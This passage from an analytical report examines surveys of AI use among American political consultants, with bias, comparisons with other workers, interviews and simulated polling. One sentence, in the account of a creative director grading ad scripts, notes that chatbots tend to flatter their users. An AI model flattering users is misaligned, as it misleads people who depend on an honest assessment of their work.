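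The membership also grew by roughly 300 between November 2024 and October 2025. If the additional members were all weekly AI users, and the others still used AI at the 2025 rate, the share of weekly users would have risen only from 59 to about 65 percent. More than 300 people probably joined, because others will have left, but new members alone would not account for a 24-point increase.

The 2025 and 2026 respondents also differed in other ways. The share who did survey research fell from 33 to 23 percent, a larger drop than chance would normally cause. The average number of kinds of work each respondent selected fell from 4.4 to about 3.8. Republicans rose from 40 to 45 percent of the sample, and independents fell from 16 to 11 percent. Republicans use AI more, so this shift raised the 2026 results slightly. Applying the 2025 party mix to the 2026 answers lowers daily use by only about one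 percentage point.

Pollsters commonly correct such differences by weighting, which means counting some people's answers more and others' less until the sample matches the population. AAPC doesn't report any weighting for either survey. It also gives no profile of its full membership, so outsiders can't weight the results themselves.

Respondents' seniority could affect the 83 percent figure. Fifty-seven percent of the 2026 respondents were owners or partners, and only 9 percent described themselves as mid-level or entry-level. Owners can buy whatever tools they like, but junior staff do much of the drafting and research for which consultants use AI, so it isn't obvious which group uses it more. The effect is probably small. If owners made up only 40 percent of the membership and were 10 points more likely than others to use AI weekly, weighting the responses to match the membership would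 lower the figure by less than two points.

### Changes in the questions

The wording of the headline question barely changed between 2025 and 2026. In both years, AAPC asked how frequently respondents "personally" used artificial intelligence tools for work and offered the same answers. The only visible difference is that the 2025 survey paired this question with one about others in the respondent's firm. The question about how effective AI had been in the respondent's own work also stayed the same.

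The questions about AI's role in campaigns did change. In 2025, AAPC asked how much of a role AI had played "in the 2024 election" and whether that role had been mostly positive or negative. In 2026, it asked both questions about "political campaigns over the past year". That year included no national election, whereas 2024 had a presidential one, so consultants who answered in 2026 were judging different, and probably smaller, campaigns.

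The charts in the 2026 deck show both years side by side under the newer wording, even though the question had changed. One chart's heading still refers to AI's impact "in 2024", although the answers below it are about the past year. The share of respondents who saw a significant or moderate role for AI and the share who called that role positive both rose by too much to be chance, but neither increase is a clean measure of changing opinion.

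The list of possible answers may also have affected the results about tasks. AAPC published results for 16 "most valuable" uses in 2025, including cheaper production, voter targeting and polling, but only eight in 2026. If the 2026 questionnaire offered only those eight, people who would have chosen one of the missing uses had to pick something else, which would raise the percentages for the remaining uses. The eight missing uses together received 38 percent of answers in 2025, enough to account for several of the small increases in 2026.

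### Whether people report their AI use accurately

Nobody checked the respondents' answers against software records. Some errors would be unintentional. A consultant may not remember whether they used a chatbot twice last week or not at all, and people differ on what counts as an AI tool. One person interviewed in 2025 listed Photoshop's AI shortcuts among the tools they used, but another consultant might not think of those as AI.

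The way a survey frames its questions can greatly affect the results. *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) examines why surveys of American workers found that 35 to 40 percent used AI on the job, while the main survey of firms found adoption of only 5 to 7 percent. It attributes the gap more to survey design than to economics. AAPC's headline question asks about personal use, so it resembles the worker surveys that produced the higher figures.

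People may also hide their use of AI because they are embarrassed by it. Ling, Kale and Imas note in *Underreporting of AI use* (2026) that surveys of AI use in the same setting can differ by up to 40 percentage points. To find out whether embarrassment was a cause, they asked 338 university students about their own use and their peers'. Psychologists call this indirect questioning, and use it because people who won't admit to a habit may attribute it to others. The students reported use about 30 percentage points higher among their peers than for themselves. Kale told The Hechinger Report, an education news outlet, that students don't want others to think them dishonest or unable to do the work. According to the outlet's column, the students may also have overestimated their peers' use, so the gap may not be due to concealment alone.

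AAPC's 2025 survey included a similar comparison, with a very different result. Respondents' own weekly use differed by three points from the use they reported for others in their firm, so there is little sign that consultants were hiding their use from the pollsters. This test is rough, because the question about colleagues covered a whole group and some respondents worked alone.

Consultants could have the opposite motive, to overstate their use of AI. In 2026, 44 percent of the respondents thought political consulting was behind other industries in adopting AI, and only 5 percent thought it was ahead. Someone who sells advice on modern campaigning may not want to admit to being behind, especially to their own professional association through a link that identifies them. This pressure may also have grown since 2025, in which case part of the rise would come from more overstatement rather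 than more use.

False claims of AI use occur in other surveys. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) asked paid survey participants whether they had used AI to complete the questionnaire. Everyone recruited through Prolific said no, but 38.8 percent of those recruited through Amazon's MTurk, another website for paid online tasks, said yes. A check for pasted text had already flagged 89.5 percent of those who said yes. The paper suggests that some of the unflagged ones clicked answers at random, which would produce false reports of use. AAPC's respondents had less reason to rush, since they were professionals answering their own association's survey, not workers paid by the task.

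Exaggeration would have to be very common to overturn the main finding. About two in five of the respondents who claimed to use AI weekly would have to be wrong for the true share to be below half. Less exaggeration could distort the finer results, such as the difference between using AI once a day and several times a day.

The organisations behind the survey had an interest in the subject. Microsoft, which sells AI tools, supported the 2025 study, as the AAPC Foundation's *A Practical Guide for Campaigns Navigating Synthetic Media Laws* also acknowledges. The 2026 deck has a line of special thanks on its cover, but its description of the method names no funder except AAPC, which commissioned the survey. AAPOR's rules require pollsters to name the original source of the money if it differs from the sponsor.

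There is no evidence that anyone altered the results to please a sponsor. Microsoft's Copilot trailed far behind ChatGPT in both years, and AAPC published many unfavourable findings about accuracy, ethics and deepfakes. A sponsor's interest is more likely to affect which questions a survey includes and which answers become headlines. AAPC promoted the first survey on its website under the title *AI is Reshaping the Consultant's Toolkit*, although 41 percent of respondents did not report using AI every week.

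### Misreadings in the coverage

The trade press introduced some errors of its own. Campaigns & Elections reported a "57 percent increase" in the use of AI several times a day, but the share of respondents using it that often had more than doubled. The magazine probably misread an AAPC chart, mistaking the 57 percent of respondents who used AI daily in 2026 for a rate of growth.

The same article misreported a 21-point rise in Democratic use and a 20-point rise in Republican use as increases of 21 and 20 percent, and concluded that both were growing at roughly the same rate. In relative terms, daily use grew much faster among Democrats, who started from a lower level.

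The magazine was also inconsistent about the base for its figures on clients' attitudes. It reported that 23 percent of all consultants had clients who were open to AI but had concerns, and that 10 percent had sceptical clients. But it described the 8 percent whose clients actively wanted AI as a share of only those whose clients had asked about it. All three figures are answers to the same question, so they must have the same base, most likely the full sample. Otherwise, nearly half of the people who received the question would have given no answer.

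A broader mistake is to apply the results to everyone who works in politics. The survey did not cover campaign staff in general or consultants outside the association, but Campaigns & Elections' *Political Pros Weigh the Pros and Cons of AI* cited it as showing that more than eight in ten "political professionals" use AI at least a few times a week. The AAPC Foundation made a similar mistake in 2025 when it wrote that 86 percent of "members" had tried AI, although about a third of the respondents were not listed as current members.

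Reports also tend to omit the margin of error. When Campaigns & Elections covered the first survey, it gave the margin of 6.8 points and mentioned the lapsed members. Its article on the second survey gave no margin, even though it highlighted the party gap, one of the least precise results in the deck.

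## Other surveys of AI use at work

A smaller survey, taken two months after AAPC's second, found similar rates of AI use. Katie Harbath, Eric Wilson, Kyle Tharp and Amanda Elliott, a group of newsletter authors and consultants, surveyed 68 campaign professionals online in May 2026. Harbath's newsletter, Anchor Change, reports that 63 percent used AI daily and another 24 percent several times a week, for a total of 87 percent. In AAPC's survey, 57 percent used it daily and 83 percent at least weekly. Because the newer survey had only 68 respondents, chance could account for both differences.

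### The survey of 68 campaign professionals

This agreement supports the 83 percent less than it seems to. Harbath doesn't explain how the organisers found respondents. They probably recruited through their own newsletters, which would mean the respondents had already chosen to read about technology in politics. Some may also be AAPC members who had answered in March. The same non-response bias could therefore have inflated both results.

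Even a random sample of 68 would have a margin of error of almost 12 points. The results by party are less precise still, because the published percentages imply about 28 Democrats and 31 Republicans. One Democrat's answer therefore changes the Democratic percentage by nearly four points.

According to Campaigns & Elections' *A New Survey Reveals How Campaign Pros Are Actually Using AI*, 77 percent of respondents used AI to increase production, which is broad enough to include most of the other uses. About two-thirds used it for research and for monitoring the news, 59 percent to draft copy, 53 percent to generate ad material and 23 percent for voter targeting. Harbath gives 22 percent for targeting, a difference of about one respondent.

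Harbath told the magazine that campaigns mainly use AI behind the scenes. That is true of the most common tasks, but more than half of respondents also used it for copy or advertising that voters might see. Voter-facing work looks rarer in the AAPC results because AAPC asked only for the most valuable uses.

A third of the 68 respondents had no AI policy of any kind. Only 12 percent always disclosed their use of AI in material for voters, and 31 percent either didn't disclose it or hadn't decided. Harbath describes the disclosure figures as shares of the people who use AI for such material, while Campaigns & Elections describes them as shares of all respondents. Either way, 12 percent is at most eight people.

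The survey also shows how much the form of a question matters. When respondents picked their main concerns from a list, 27 percent chose a backlash from voters, but 60 percent said they were very or somewhat concerned about one when the organisers asked directly.

Anchor Change's *The partisan divide in campaign AI use* found that 61 percent of Republicans and 25 percent of Democrats reported generating images, video or audio with AI. Republicans were also more likely to have no AI policy (52 percent, compared with 21 percent of Democrats). Chance is unlikely to explain gaps this large, even in groups of about 30, but the way people came to take the survey could still have produced them.

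But 86 percent of the Democrats thought AI would be essential to staying competitive within one or two election cycles, compared with 65 percent of the Republicans. In the AAPC survey, though, 43 percent of Democratic consultants expected AI's future impact on campaigns to be negative and 27 percent expected it to be positive. The two results are compatible, since people can feel obliged to use a tool that they expect to do harm.

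### Why the two surveys disagree about tools

The surveys differ most on which products each party uses.

| Tool | Democrats, AAPC, March | Democrats, Anchor Change, May | Republicans, AAPC, March | Republicans, Anchor Change, May |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 77% | 43% | 67% | 74% |
| Claude | 45% | 82% | 34% | 58% |
| Grok | 5% | 4% | 25% | 45% |
| Custom tools | 3% | 29% | 14% | 23% |

Campaigns & Elections called Claude the "model of choice" for 82 percent of Democrats and ChatGPT the most used tool for 74 percent of Republicans. Harbath reports only that these shares use the products. The Democratic figures for Claude and ChatGPT add up to 125 percent, so at least a quarter of the Democrats named both, and the figures don't show which one they preferred.

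Part of the disagreement may come from the wording of the questions. The AAPC Foundation (2025) asked about the respondent's whole firm, and AAPC probably did so again in 2026. A product then counts as used if any colleague uses it, which would raise every figure. This could help explain why ChatGPT's figure was so much higher among AAPC's Democrats, but not why Claude's was so much lower.

The two months between the surveys don't explain the gap either. Claude's share in the AAPC surveys rose by 32 points in ten months. At that pace, it would have gained another six or seven points by May, far less than the 37-point gap among Democrats.

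Harbath suggested to Campaigns & Elections that politics played a part, because Claude's maker, Anthropic, was in a dispute with the Pentagon. The Pentagon had called the company an "unacceptable risk" to national security. The dispute might have pushed Democrats towards Claude and Republicans away from it. But the Republicans in the May survey also used Claude far more than those in AAPC's survey did.

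The most likely explanation is who answered the survey. Claude is still used mainly by specialists. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 adults in February 2026, found that 44 percent used ChatGPT and 6 percent used Claude. A survey that attracts technology enthusiasts will therefore find a much higher share of Claude users. Employers also influence which tools people use. The Democratic National Committee, for example, bans ChatGPT and Claude. Among 28 Democrats, five colleagues whose organisation subscribes to Claude would account for 18 percentage points.

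AAPC's figures are the better guide to what consultants use, because they come from a membership list and from about 96 people in each party. Both surveys found that Grok is used mostly by Republicans and that Claude is more common among Democrats. They found opposite partisan gaps for ChatGPT and custom tools. AAPC counted only custom AI built for political use, while the May survey counted any tool built by a respondent's team or its suppliers.

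### American workers

Gallup's polls of American employees are closely comparable to the AAPC survey because Gallup's threshold for frequent use, a few times a week or more, is the same as AAPC's for weekly use. When Gallup (2026) surveyed 23,717 employees in February 2026, 28 percent were frequent users and 13 percent used AI daily. A month later, frequent use among consultants was about three times as high, and daily use was more than four times as high. Employees' use has grown slowly since then, reaching 32 percent for frequent use and 16 percent for daily use in August, according to Gallup's results page, *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

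In Pew's February survey, 38 percent of employed adults said they used chatbots for tasks at work. Pew didn't ask how often, so the right comparison is with the roughly 95 percent of AAPC respondents who used AI for work at all. Pew also found that 24 percent of adults used chatbots daily, but that figure includes private use and people without jobs.

An earlier Pew question produced a much lower number. In September 2025, 21 percent of workers said at least some of their work was done with AI, according to SSRS's *About 1 in 5 U.S. workers now use AI in their job*. Another 65 percent said they didn't use it much or at all. AAPC set no minimum for what counts as use, so someone who reported daily use in its survey might reasonably tell Pew that AI does little of their work.

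Consultants who use AI also use it more often than other users do. The U.S. Census Bureau's *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week* (2026) describes a March 2026 survey in which 26 percent of people aged 18 to 49 who used AI at work had done so daily in the past week, as had 20 percent of older users. About 60 percent of AAPC respondents who used AI were daily users.

Much of the gap in AI use between consultants and other workers comes from differences in their jobs. A national average includes cooks, nurses and warehouse staff, who have fewer documents to draft or summarise. In *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) showed workers ten tasks typical of their occupation and asked which they performed and which they used AI for. Adoption was highest in management and professional jobs, and in tasks such as analysing data and writing. Jobs with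 a lot of autonomy, which owners of small consulting firms have, also had higher adoption than the nature of the work would predict. But in most occupations, fewer than half of workers had adopted AI.

Daily AI use is still more common among political consultants than among other office workers. Gallup found in August that 44 percent of workers in technology, 29 percent in finance and 24 percent in professional services used AI daily. Five months earlier, the share among AAPC's respondents was well above all three figures.

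Seniority explains some of the difference, since most of AAPC's respondents were owners or partners. In Gallup's *AI and Workplace Productivity* (2026), 51 percent of leaders used AI frequently in the second quarter of 2026, compared with 36 percent of managers and 26 percent of employees who don't manage anyone. Gallup doesn't publish a figure for leaders in technology or professional services, whose rate might be close to the consultants' 83 percent.

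Consultants are more unusual in how often they use AI than in what they use it for. *Organizational AI Adoption Jumps Six Points* (Kemp, 2026) reports from Gallup's data that the most common uses among workers who used AI were writing and editing (51 percent) and research (49 percent). Sixteen percent used it for automation and 16 percent for coding.

### Public relations and policy research

Public relations resembles political consulting more than most jobs do, and 18 percent of AAPC's respondents did press or public relations work. Muck Rack (2026), which sells software to the public relations industry, found that 76 percent of the professionals it surveyed used generative AI, about the same as a year earlier. According to PRSA's *Majority of PR Pros Using AI, Survey Finds* (2026), Muck Rack surveyed 564 professionals in December 2025, and 7 percent of them neither used generative AI nor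 planned to.

Muck Rack reports that 38 percent used AI daily to brainstorm ideas, headlines or messages, and another 39 percent weekly. These are probably shares of AI users only, because they add up to 77 percent and only 76 percent of respondents used AI at all. In that case, about 59 percent of all public relations professionals brainstormed with AI at least once a week. Others will have used it weekly only for writing or editing, so weekly use for any purpose was between 59 and 76 percent. Even the top of that range is below the consultants' 83 percent, although AAPC asked its question three months later.

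Fifty-one percent of the public relations professionals worked in organisations with a policy on AI use, up from 21 percent in 2024. Harbath's finding that a third of campaign professionals have no policy therefore doesn't suggest that campaigns are unusually careless. It may even make them look more careful than they are, because a policy "of any kind" can be informal. Only 32 percent of the Democrats and 10 percent of the Republicans in the May survey had a formal policy.

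The Association for Public Policy Analysis and Management (APPAM) surveyed policy researchers much as AAPC surveyed consultants. It invited people through social media, its newsletter and an email from its president, and received 322 responses from members and non-members in April and May 2026. APPAM's *2026 AI Survey* (2026) found that nearly two-thirds used AI in their work at least weekly. An open invitation should attract AI enthusiasts at least as strongly as AAPC's personal links did, so self-selection alone does not easily explain the consultants' higher figure.

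### Federal policymakers and their staff

The group most like the consultants is federal policymakers, whom many consultants help to elect. Penta Group, an advisory firm, surveyed 2,060 federal policymakers and senior staff in Congress, the administration and federal agencies. Six in ten used AI at least once a day, according to Axios' *AI use surges among policymakers* (2026), about the same share as among consultants. They used it mostly for background research (42 percent), for writing and editing statements, memos and reports (40 percent) and for brainstorming (34 percent). Twenty-seven percent said AI informed their perspective on a topic, up from 17 percent in 2025. Axios doesn't explain how Penta chose the respondents.

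Senior people in Washington are far from typical of government employees in their use of AI. Only 21 percent of public-sector employees used AI daily or several times a week in late 2025, according to Gallup figures reported by Smart Cities Dive, a trade news site.

The party gap is also similar. Sixty-nine percent of Republican policymakers and 57 percent of Democratic ones used AI daily, compared with 64 and 49 percent of consultants. American workers in general don't show this Republican lead. Bloom and Makridis found that Democrats tend to hold jobs more exposed to AI, and that the party gap in AI use disappears among people with the same education, industry and occupation. So the Republican lead in these two surveys probably has more to do with political workplaces, including employers' rules and clients' attitudes, than with party loyalty.

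Congress also offers a rare check on self-reported AI use. The House of Representatives bought 6,000 licences for Microsoft's Copilot in 2025, and roughly half are now in use, according to *Chatbots are doing the work of Congress with little oversight*, a Washington Post investigation published in The Philadelphia Inquirer. Staff who don't use Copilot may still use AI, since both chambers also allow ChatGPT and Gemini, and Copilot is designed to refuse political requests such as criticism of a party. A count of licences for one product can therefore miss much of the AI use in an office.

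Some claims about Washington are less reliable. According to the headline of a press release carried by Agility PR Solutions' *2026 Media Habits Report* (2026), 96 percent of Washington policy insiders use AI daily. The text beneath it gives 96 percent as the share who use AI tools "personally or professionally", without stating how often.

### Are consultants behind other industries?

The evidence suggests that political consultants use AI more often than workers in other industries, but only 5 percent of respondents to AAPC's 2026 survey thought political consulting was ahead in adopting AI. Another 44 percent thought it was behind, and 43 percent thought it was about the same.

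| Group | Daily use | A few times a week or more |
|---|---|---|
| Campaign professionals, May 2026 (Anchor Change) | 63% | 87% |
| Political consultants, March 2026 (AAPC) | 57% | 83% |
| Federal policymakers and senior staff, 2026 (Axios) | about 60% | not published |
| Policy researchers, spring 2026 (APPAM) | not published | nearly two-thirds (at least weekly) |
| Public relations, December 2025 (Muck Rack) | at least 29% (estimate) | 59% to 76% (estimate, at least weekly) |
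| Technology employees, late 2025 (Gallup) | not published | 57% |
| All employees, February 2026 (Gallup) | 13% | 28% |

Non-response bias could shrink the consultants' lead but is unlikely to undo most of it. If non-respondents resembled the 2025 sample, weekly use across AAPC's whole membership would be about 61 percent. That would still be more than twice the rate for all employees and slightly above the rate for technology employees a few months earlier. It would no longer put consultants clearly ahead of people in public relations or policy research.

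AAPC didn't define adoption or name an industry to compare with, so consultants may have been thinking of something other than how often people use AI. They could have had in mind software companies that have rebuilt their work around AI. There is less evidence on that kind of adoption, and it is less favorable to consultants. In March 2026, 13 percent of consultants actively used AI agents, and Muck Rack found that 12 percent of AI users in public relations did so. Judged by agent use, "about the same," the answer 43 percent gave, is better supported.

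## Interviews and reporting on how consultants work with AI

Interviews can show how consultants use AI at each stage of a job and where a person checks the output, which neither AAPC survey measured.

The pollsters for the 2025 AAPC study chose 15 current members to interview, with a mix of parties, specialties, firm sizes and years of experience. This mix captures a range of habits but can't show how common each one is. The association published only selected quotations, with identifying details removed, so readers can't tell what the pollsters left out.

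Several interviewees used AI at the start of a job. One called it a "launch pad" for longer writing and also used it to vary social media captions. Another used it for brainstorming, project timelines and quick data searches. The consultant who wanted 30 bad ideas from ChatGPT in five minutes worked similarly. Mistakes are riskier in data searches than in brainstorming, because a consultant can discard a bad idea, but a wrong number could end up in a memo.

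Mistakes matter more in computer code. A consultant who wrote code with Claude reported that it saved time and eliminated "a lot of error". This consultant knew enough programming to spot-check the code and find mistakes. A colleague without that knowledge might save as much time but miss the errors.

One interviewee preferred ChatGPT, others on the team used different products, and the designers relied on AI features in Adobe's software. An owner answering a survey for such a firm could easily forget some of these tools.

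### Fear of a backlash

Researchers at the University of Texas at Austin interviewed political professionals in early 2024 for a report called *Political Machines*. According to Hendrix (2024), in *How Are Political Campaigners in the US Using Generative AI?*, they spoke to four Republican and eight Democratic consultants, three sellers of political AI tools, a candidate and several outside experts. In *Forget Deepfakes*, two of the researchers, Jackson and Martin (2024), write that analysts were already giving spreadsheets to chatbots for a "first pass" at the data. They thought the press had paid too much attention to AI-made content and too little to AI that summarises what voters say. Summarising grew more than any other use in the 2026 AAPC results, which supports their view.

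Some interviewees expected politics to adopt AI more slowly than other industries, because campaigns close after the election and have no permanent staff to train. But Woolley and Trauthig (2024), in *Self-Regulation Won't Prevent Problematic Political Uses of Generative AI*, concluded from interviews with digital marketing experts that AI was already a core campaign tool. That was probably more true of those experts than of political consultants in general, because researchers who look for people to talk about AI tend to find people who use it. One of AAPC's interviewees, who used ChatGPT almost every day in 2025, would probably have reported no use a year earlier.

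*Promise and Peril* (Jackson and Harper, 2025) draws on 20 interviews with consultants from both parties, AI vendors, technology workers and others. One of its main findings, as summarised by Tuquero (2026) in a PolitiFact article, is that campaigns were wary of generative AI because they feared a bad reaction from the press and the public. The study came out in November 2025, but the finding describes the 2024 cycle because the interviews took place between October and December 2024, half of them before the election.

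Campaigns that experimented with AI in public got plenty of attention. Three presidential candidates, Francis Suarez, Dean Phillips and Robert F. Kennedy Jr., offered voters chatbot versions of themselves. OpenAI suspended the Phillips and Kennedy bots, although Kennedy's returned with a different provider. The Center for Democracy & Technology, the nonprofit that published the study, credits AI companies' policies with preventing some misuse in 2024 but says these norms are now "crumbling".

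Some campaigns have since begun to see press attention as a reason to use AI. In 2025, Andrew Cuomo's campaign for mayor of New York released an AI-made ad showing him as a subway driver, a stock trader and a window cleaner. His spokesperson told NOTUS, a Washington news site, that the campaign wanted an ad cartoonish enough to stand out from other political ads on television. A Republican ad maker made the same argument to Campaigns & Elections, adding that AI could help a little-known state legislative candidate get noticed.

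Campaigns seem to have become willing to use AI faster than they have become willing to admit it. *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns* (Gueorguieva, Tran and Weber, 2026) found that detectable AI content from campaigns increased between 2023 and 2025, and that campaigns often didn't disclose it. The Republican strategist Eric Wilson told The New York Times that campaigns were using AI for emails, press releases and video editing, but that "you're just not going to see people bragging about it", according to The Decoder's summary, *US campaigns now run on AI at nearly every step*. This reluctance also affects what reporters learn, because the people most willing to describe their methods under their own names are often those who sell AI services or want to look innovative.

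### Three tasks, step by step

In *AI Didn't Make Me Faster. It Made Me Better* (Campaigns & Elections, 2026), Trent Wisecup, a creative director at the Republican firm FP1, describes how he uses AI to write ad scripts. He gave Gemini 125 of his own award-winning ads as examples. Gemini now grades each new script, and he revises it until it gets an A. Because chatbots tend to flatter their users, he then asks Claude for a second grade and instructs both models to be honest. For the most important projects, he also tests the script on two invented voters, a man and a woman typical of the voters the candidate needs. Each has a job, hometown, marital status and AI-made portrait.

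Wisecup judges every revision himself, but no step includes a real voter, and Gemini may grade a script highly partly because the script resembles his earlier ads. AI has also added "significant hours" to his week, whereas he used to write a script good enough for a client in about five minutes. He thinks the ads are better, but his only evidence is his own judgment.

Open-ended survey questions let people answer in their own words, so pollsters have to sort hundreds or thousands of replies into categories before they can count them. The polling firm GQR writes in *AI is coming for polling, too* that AI can do this much faster, with human assistance. But David Kanevsky, whose firm 3D Strategic Research worked on both AAPC surveys, told NOTUS in autumn 2025 that AI wasn't yet good enough to classify open-ended answers, though he saw great potential in using it to draft questionnaires, code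 and memos. A pollster can test AI's sorting on a particular survey by having a person sort a sample of the answers and comparing the results.

Campaigns also use AI to summarise conversations with voters. In Pennsylvania's 10th Congressional District, a 29-year-old told two canvassers from the Democratic group Swing Left that AI was "terrible". An AI app then combined his comments with hundreds of similar conversations and sent the main points to the campaign, according to The Decoder. A campaign that keeps the canvassers' original notes can check whether the summary is fair, but not whether the people who answered the door resemble those who didn't.

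Shamaine Daniels, a Pennsylvania candidate, tried an earlier version of this with an AI telephone caller named Ashley. Software could record and transcribe every call, and AI could summarise the transcripts. Daniels told Jackson and Martin that a two-question poll had cost $15,000 in 2023 and that Ashley cost much less. Ashley's longest conversation lasted about three minutes.

Mistakes matter more in opposition research. The Decoder reports that the Democratic group American Bridge 21st Century used AI to vet about 250 Republican candidates. A false summary could end up in an attack ad, so someone has to check each claim against the original vote, speech or court record. Some campaigns avoid such risks by limiting AI to simpler work. In Washington, D.C., Janeese Lewis George's mayoral campaign used AI to find duplicate records and standardise formatting but banned its use for writing and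 decision-making, according to The 51st's *How D.C.'s political campaigns are (and aren't) using AI*.

### Simulated voters

Simulated polling replaces the people in a poll with AI agents. The software creates voters with particular ages, backgrounds and political views, asks an AI model how each would answer, and adds up the results. Republicans are using a platform called Aaru to poll simulated voters about candidates and issues and to predict how people will respond to ads. Those who have used it told Axios that it recreates the voters in a particular area well and is much faster and cheaper than ordinary polling.

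Republicans also use MiroFish, which tries to forecast how opinion will change. A campaign loads polling data and news stories into it and asks, for example, how the end of the Iran war would affect voters. SourceForge, a software hosting site, describes it as a simulated world of thousands of agents, each with its own memory and rules of behaviour. The project advertises itself as "Predicting Anything", a claim that House of Ethics' *The MiroFish Mirage?* questions. Forecasts like these are hard to check because each event happens only once. They also depend on the polls the campaign supplies, so campaigns still need to interview real people.

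Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* describes a test of the general method in real elections. The survey firm simulated 1,000 voters in each of 14 states, drawing them from a detailed breakdown of the population, adjusted to match the 2024 results and current party identification. It used a version of OpenAI's GPT-6 to estimate how each would vote. The firm fixed its forecasts five weeks before the election, so the model could not have learned the results in training. It later compared the forecasts, and the polling averages from the day it fixed them, with preliminary results.

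| Performance in 14 Senate races | Simulated voters | Polling averages |
|---|---|---|
| Typical error in the margin between the parties | 8.3 points | 6.4 points |
| Average error in the Republicans' favour | 5.7 points | 3.8 points |
| Typical error after removing that average error | about 6 points | about 5 points |
| Winners predicted correctly | 9 | 10 |

The typical error here is the root-mean-square error, which is the square root of the average squared error across the races. Subtracting the square of the average error before taking the root gives the third row. It shows that about half of the simulation's disadvantage came from overestimating Republicans more than the polls did. The simulation may have ranked the races from safest to closest nearly as well as the polls did. Fourteen races are too few to be sure, and Verasight had an interest in the outcome because it sells surveys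 of real people.

An academic test erred in the opposite direction. In *Polling Without People*, Jonaitis, Corcoran and colleagues (2026) gave simulated voters biographies, memories of major events and, in some cases, news to read. Their model put Democrats 18.7 points ahead in the national House vote, compared with 8.7 points in the polling average. Even if the House polls underestimated Democrats by as much as the Senate polls did, the simulation would still have been about six points too favourable to them. Campaigns therefore can't correct simulated polls by assuming they always favour the same party.

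Verasight also found that its simulated voters reproduced the direction of most differences between demographic groups but understated how large those differences were. The simulations were least accurate for young people, independents and people who hadn't voted in 2024, who are often the voters a campaign most wants to persuade or bring to the polls.

Earlier research found similar problems. In Campaigns & Elections' *Synthetic Voters Aren’t Voters* (2026), Allen Porter cites a comparison of AI-generated answers with a long-running academic survey of American voters. Forty-eight percent of the statistical relationships in the AI data differed significantly from those in the human data, and nearly a third of those, or roughly 15 percent of all the relationships tested, pointed in the opposite direction. The results also changed after an update to the AI model.

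González-Bustamante, Verelst and Cisternas (2025), in *Emulating Public Opinion*, compared 189,696 simulated profiles with answers from a Chilean survey. Accuracy was above 90 percent on questions about trust but varied considerably across other questions. *Validating LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Samples* (2026) recommends testing each simulation for the specific purpose it will serve. Accurate results on trust in institutions are not a reason to believe a simulated poll about a new candidate.

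These findings don't prove that Aaru's customers are wrong, because none of the tests used Aaru's system. The tests also measured survey answers and voting intentions, not whether simulated voters can identify the more persuasive of two ads. Wisecup writes that his invented panels "rival the best focus groups" he has ever attended, and they may well help him notice a weak line in a script. But Porter warns that simulated answers are risky because they sound reasonable, so a consultant's good impression of them is poor evidence that real voters would agree.

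### Why Republicans use AI more

Axios found worries about privacy and jobs among Democrats, which may help explain the party gap. The Decoder reports that progressive groups have received angry emails about their use of AI and that unionised campaign staff fear for their jobs, while Republican strategists face less resistance from colleagues. Privacy explains the gap less fully, since Republican consultants also handle voter files and confidential polls, but Democrats may be less willing to trust AI companies with this data.

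As of April 2026, the Democratic National Committee had banned ChatGPT and Claude but still let staff use Gemini for coding, data analysis and other work. A committee official told Axios that staff use had increased that year under the policy. The National Democratic Training Committee, a separate group, has published a playbook for using AI, according to Schneier on Security's *AI Is Changing How Politics Is Practiced in America* (2025). But it rejects AI-generated videos of opponents, which Wilson considers acceptable if they reflect real statements.

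Republican organisations have been more willing to use AI in public. The National Republican Senatorial Committee uses it to make ads, analyse data and find new small donors. A spokesperson told NOTUS that AI could save thousands of dollars and hours or days of work. The Republican firm Push Digital Group announced that it was going "all in" on AI, using it to produce hundreds of versions of clients' ads.

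The White House has also set an example. When Mike Collins was criticized for his deepfake of Jon Ossoff, he answered that his team was "doing it just like the White House". Isabel Linzer, a policy analyst at CDT, told Tuquero that President Trump's use of AI images was a "really normalizing force". This helps explain why Republicans use AI in ads, but it is a less convincing explanation for private work such as drafting memos. The White House was posting AI content between the two AAPC surveys, yet daily use rose by about as much among Democratic consultants as among Republican ones.

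Larreal (2026), in *Lawmakers on Capitol Hill Are Learning to Love AI*, reports that some Democrats were pressing their party to catch up by using more AI content in its messaging. In November, Mesa (2026), in *Democrats’ AI Dilemma*, described a program that a staffer for the House Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, had built largely with Claude. It searched 114,647 social media posts and drafted lines for Jeffries to use against Republicans. His office said he didn't know about the program and had never used its material. If so, party leaders may know little about how their own staff use AI, and official rules may not reflect what staff do.

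### Effects on jobs

The AAPC Foundation reports that the consultants AAPC interviewed in 2025 expected AI to free their staff for more valuable work and didn't expect mass job losses. In the 2026 survey, only 15 percent of respondents ranked lost jobs or less need for skilled consultants among their top three concerns about AI in campaigns, about the same as in 2025. But they had to choose among nine concerns, and many chose deepfakes and misinformation. Most respondents were owners or partners, who decide whether to replace someone's work with AI and are less likely to lose their own jobs to it.

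Outside suppliers may be the first to lose work to AI. Some consultants told NOTUS that they used AI to turn text into voiceovers, which a campaign might otherwise pay a voice actor to record. Zohran Mamdani, Cuomo's main opponent, criticised the subway-driver ad for replacing filmmakers. In Washington, D.C., the council candidate Dwight Davis used AI to make a beat for an advertising truck in the style of go-go, a genre from the city. He told The 51st that this was a missed opportunity for a local band, but that he had contacted some and heard nothing back.

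Julie Sweet of the AAPC told NOTUS that AI helps small campaigns that need many digital ads but don't have a $200,000 production budget. An AI-made ad takes work from actors and film crews if it replaces a planned shoot, but not if the campaign could never have afforded to hire them. Nobody interviewed gave figures for how often each happens, so these accounts can't show how much income performers and production crews have lost.

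Clients may limit how much firms use AI. Topher Williams, who founded the Democratic firm Flatirons Strategies, told NOTUS that smart campaigns wouldn't want to hire a consultant who relied on AI for all their posts, images and videos.

The effects inside firms may take longer to appear. A Democratic consultant told Campaigns & Elections that the "boring stuff" firms now give to AI used to help junior employees learn the trade. The consultant thought new kinds of work might replace it, as they did when campaigns moved online and younger people with digital skills found jobs. Drafting and summarising, the two uses AAPC's respondents named most often in 2026, are typical junior tasks. But few of those respondents were junior employees, so the survey contains little from the people whose training is most at risk.

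## What spending records and advertisements show

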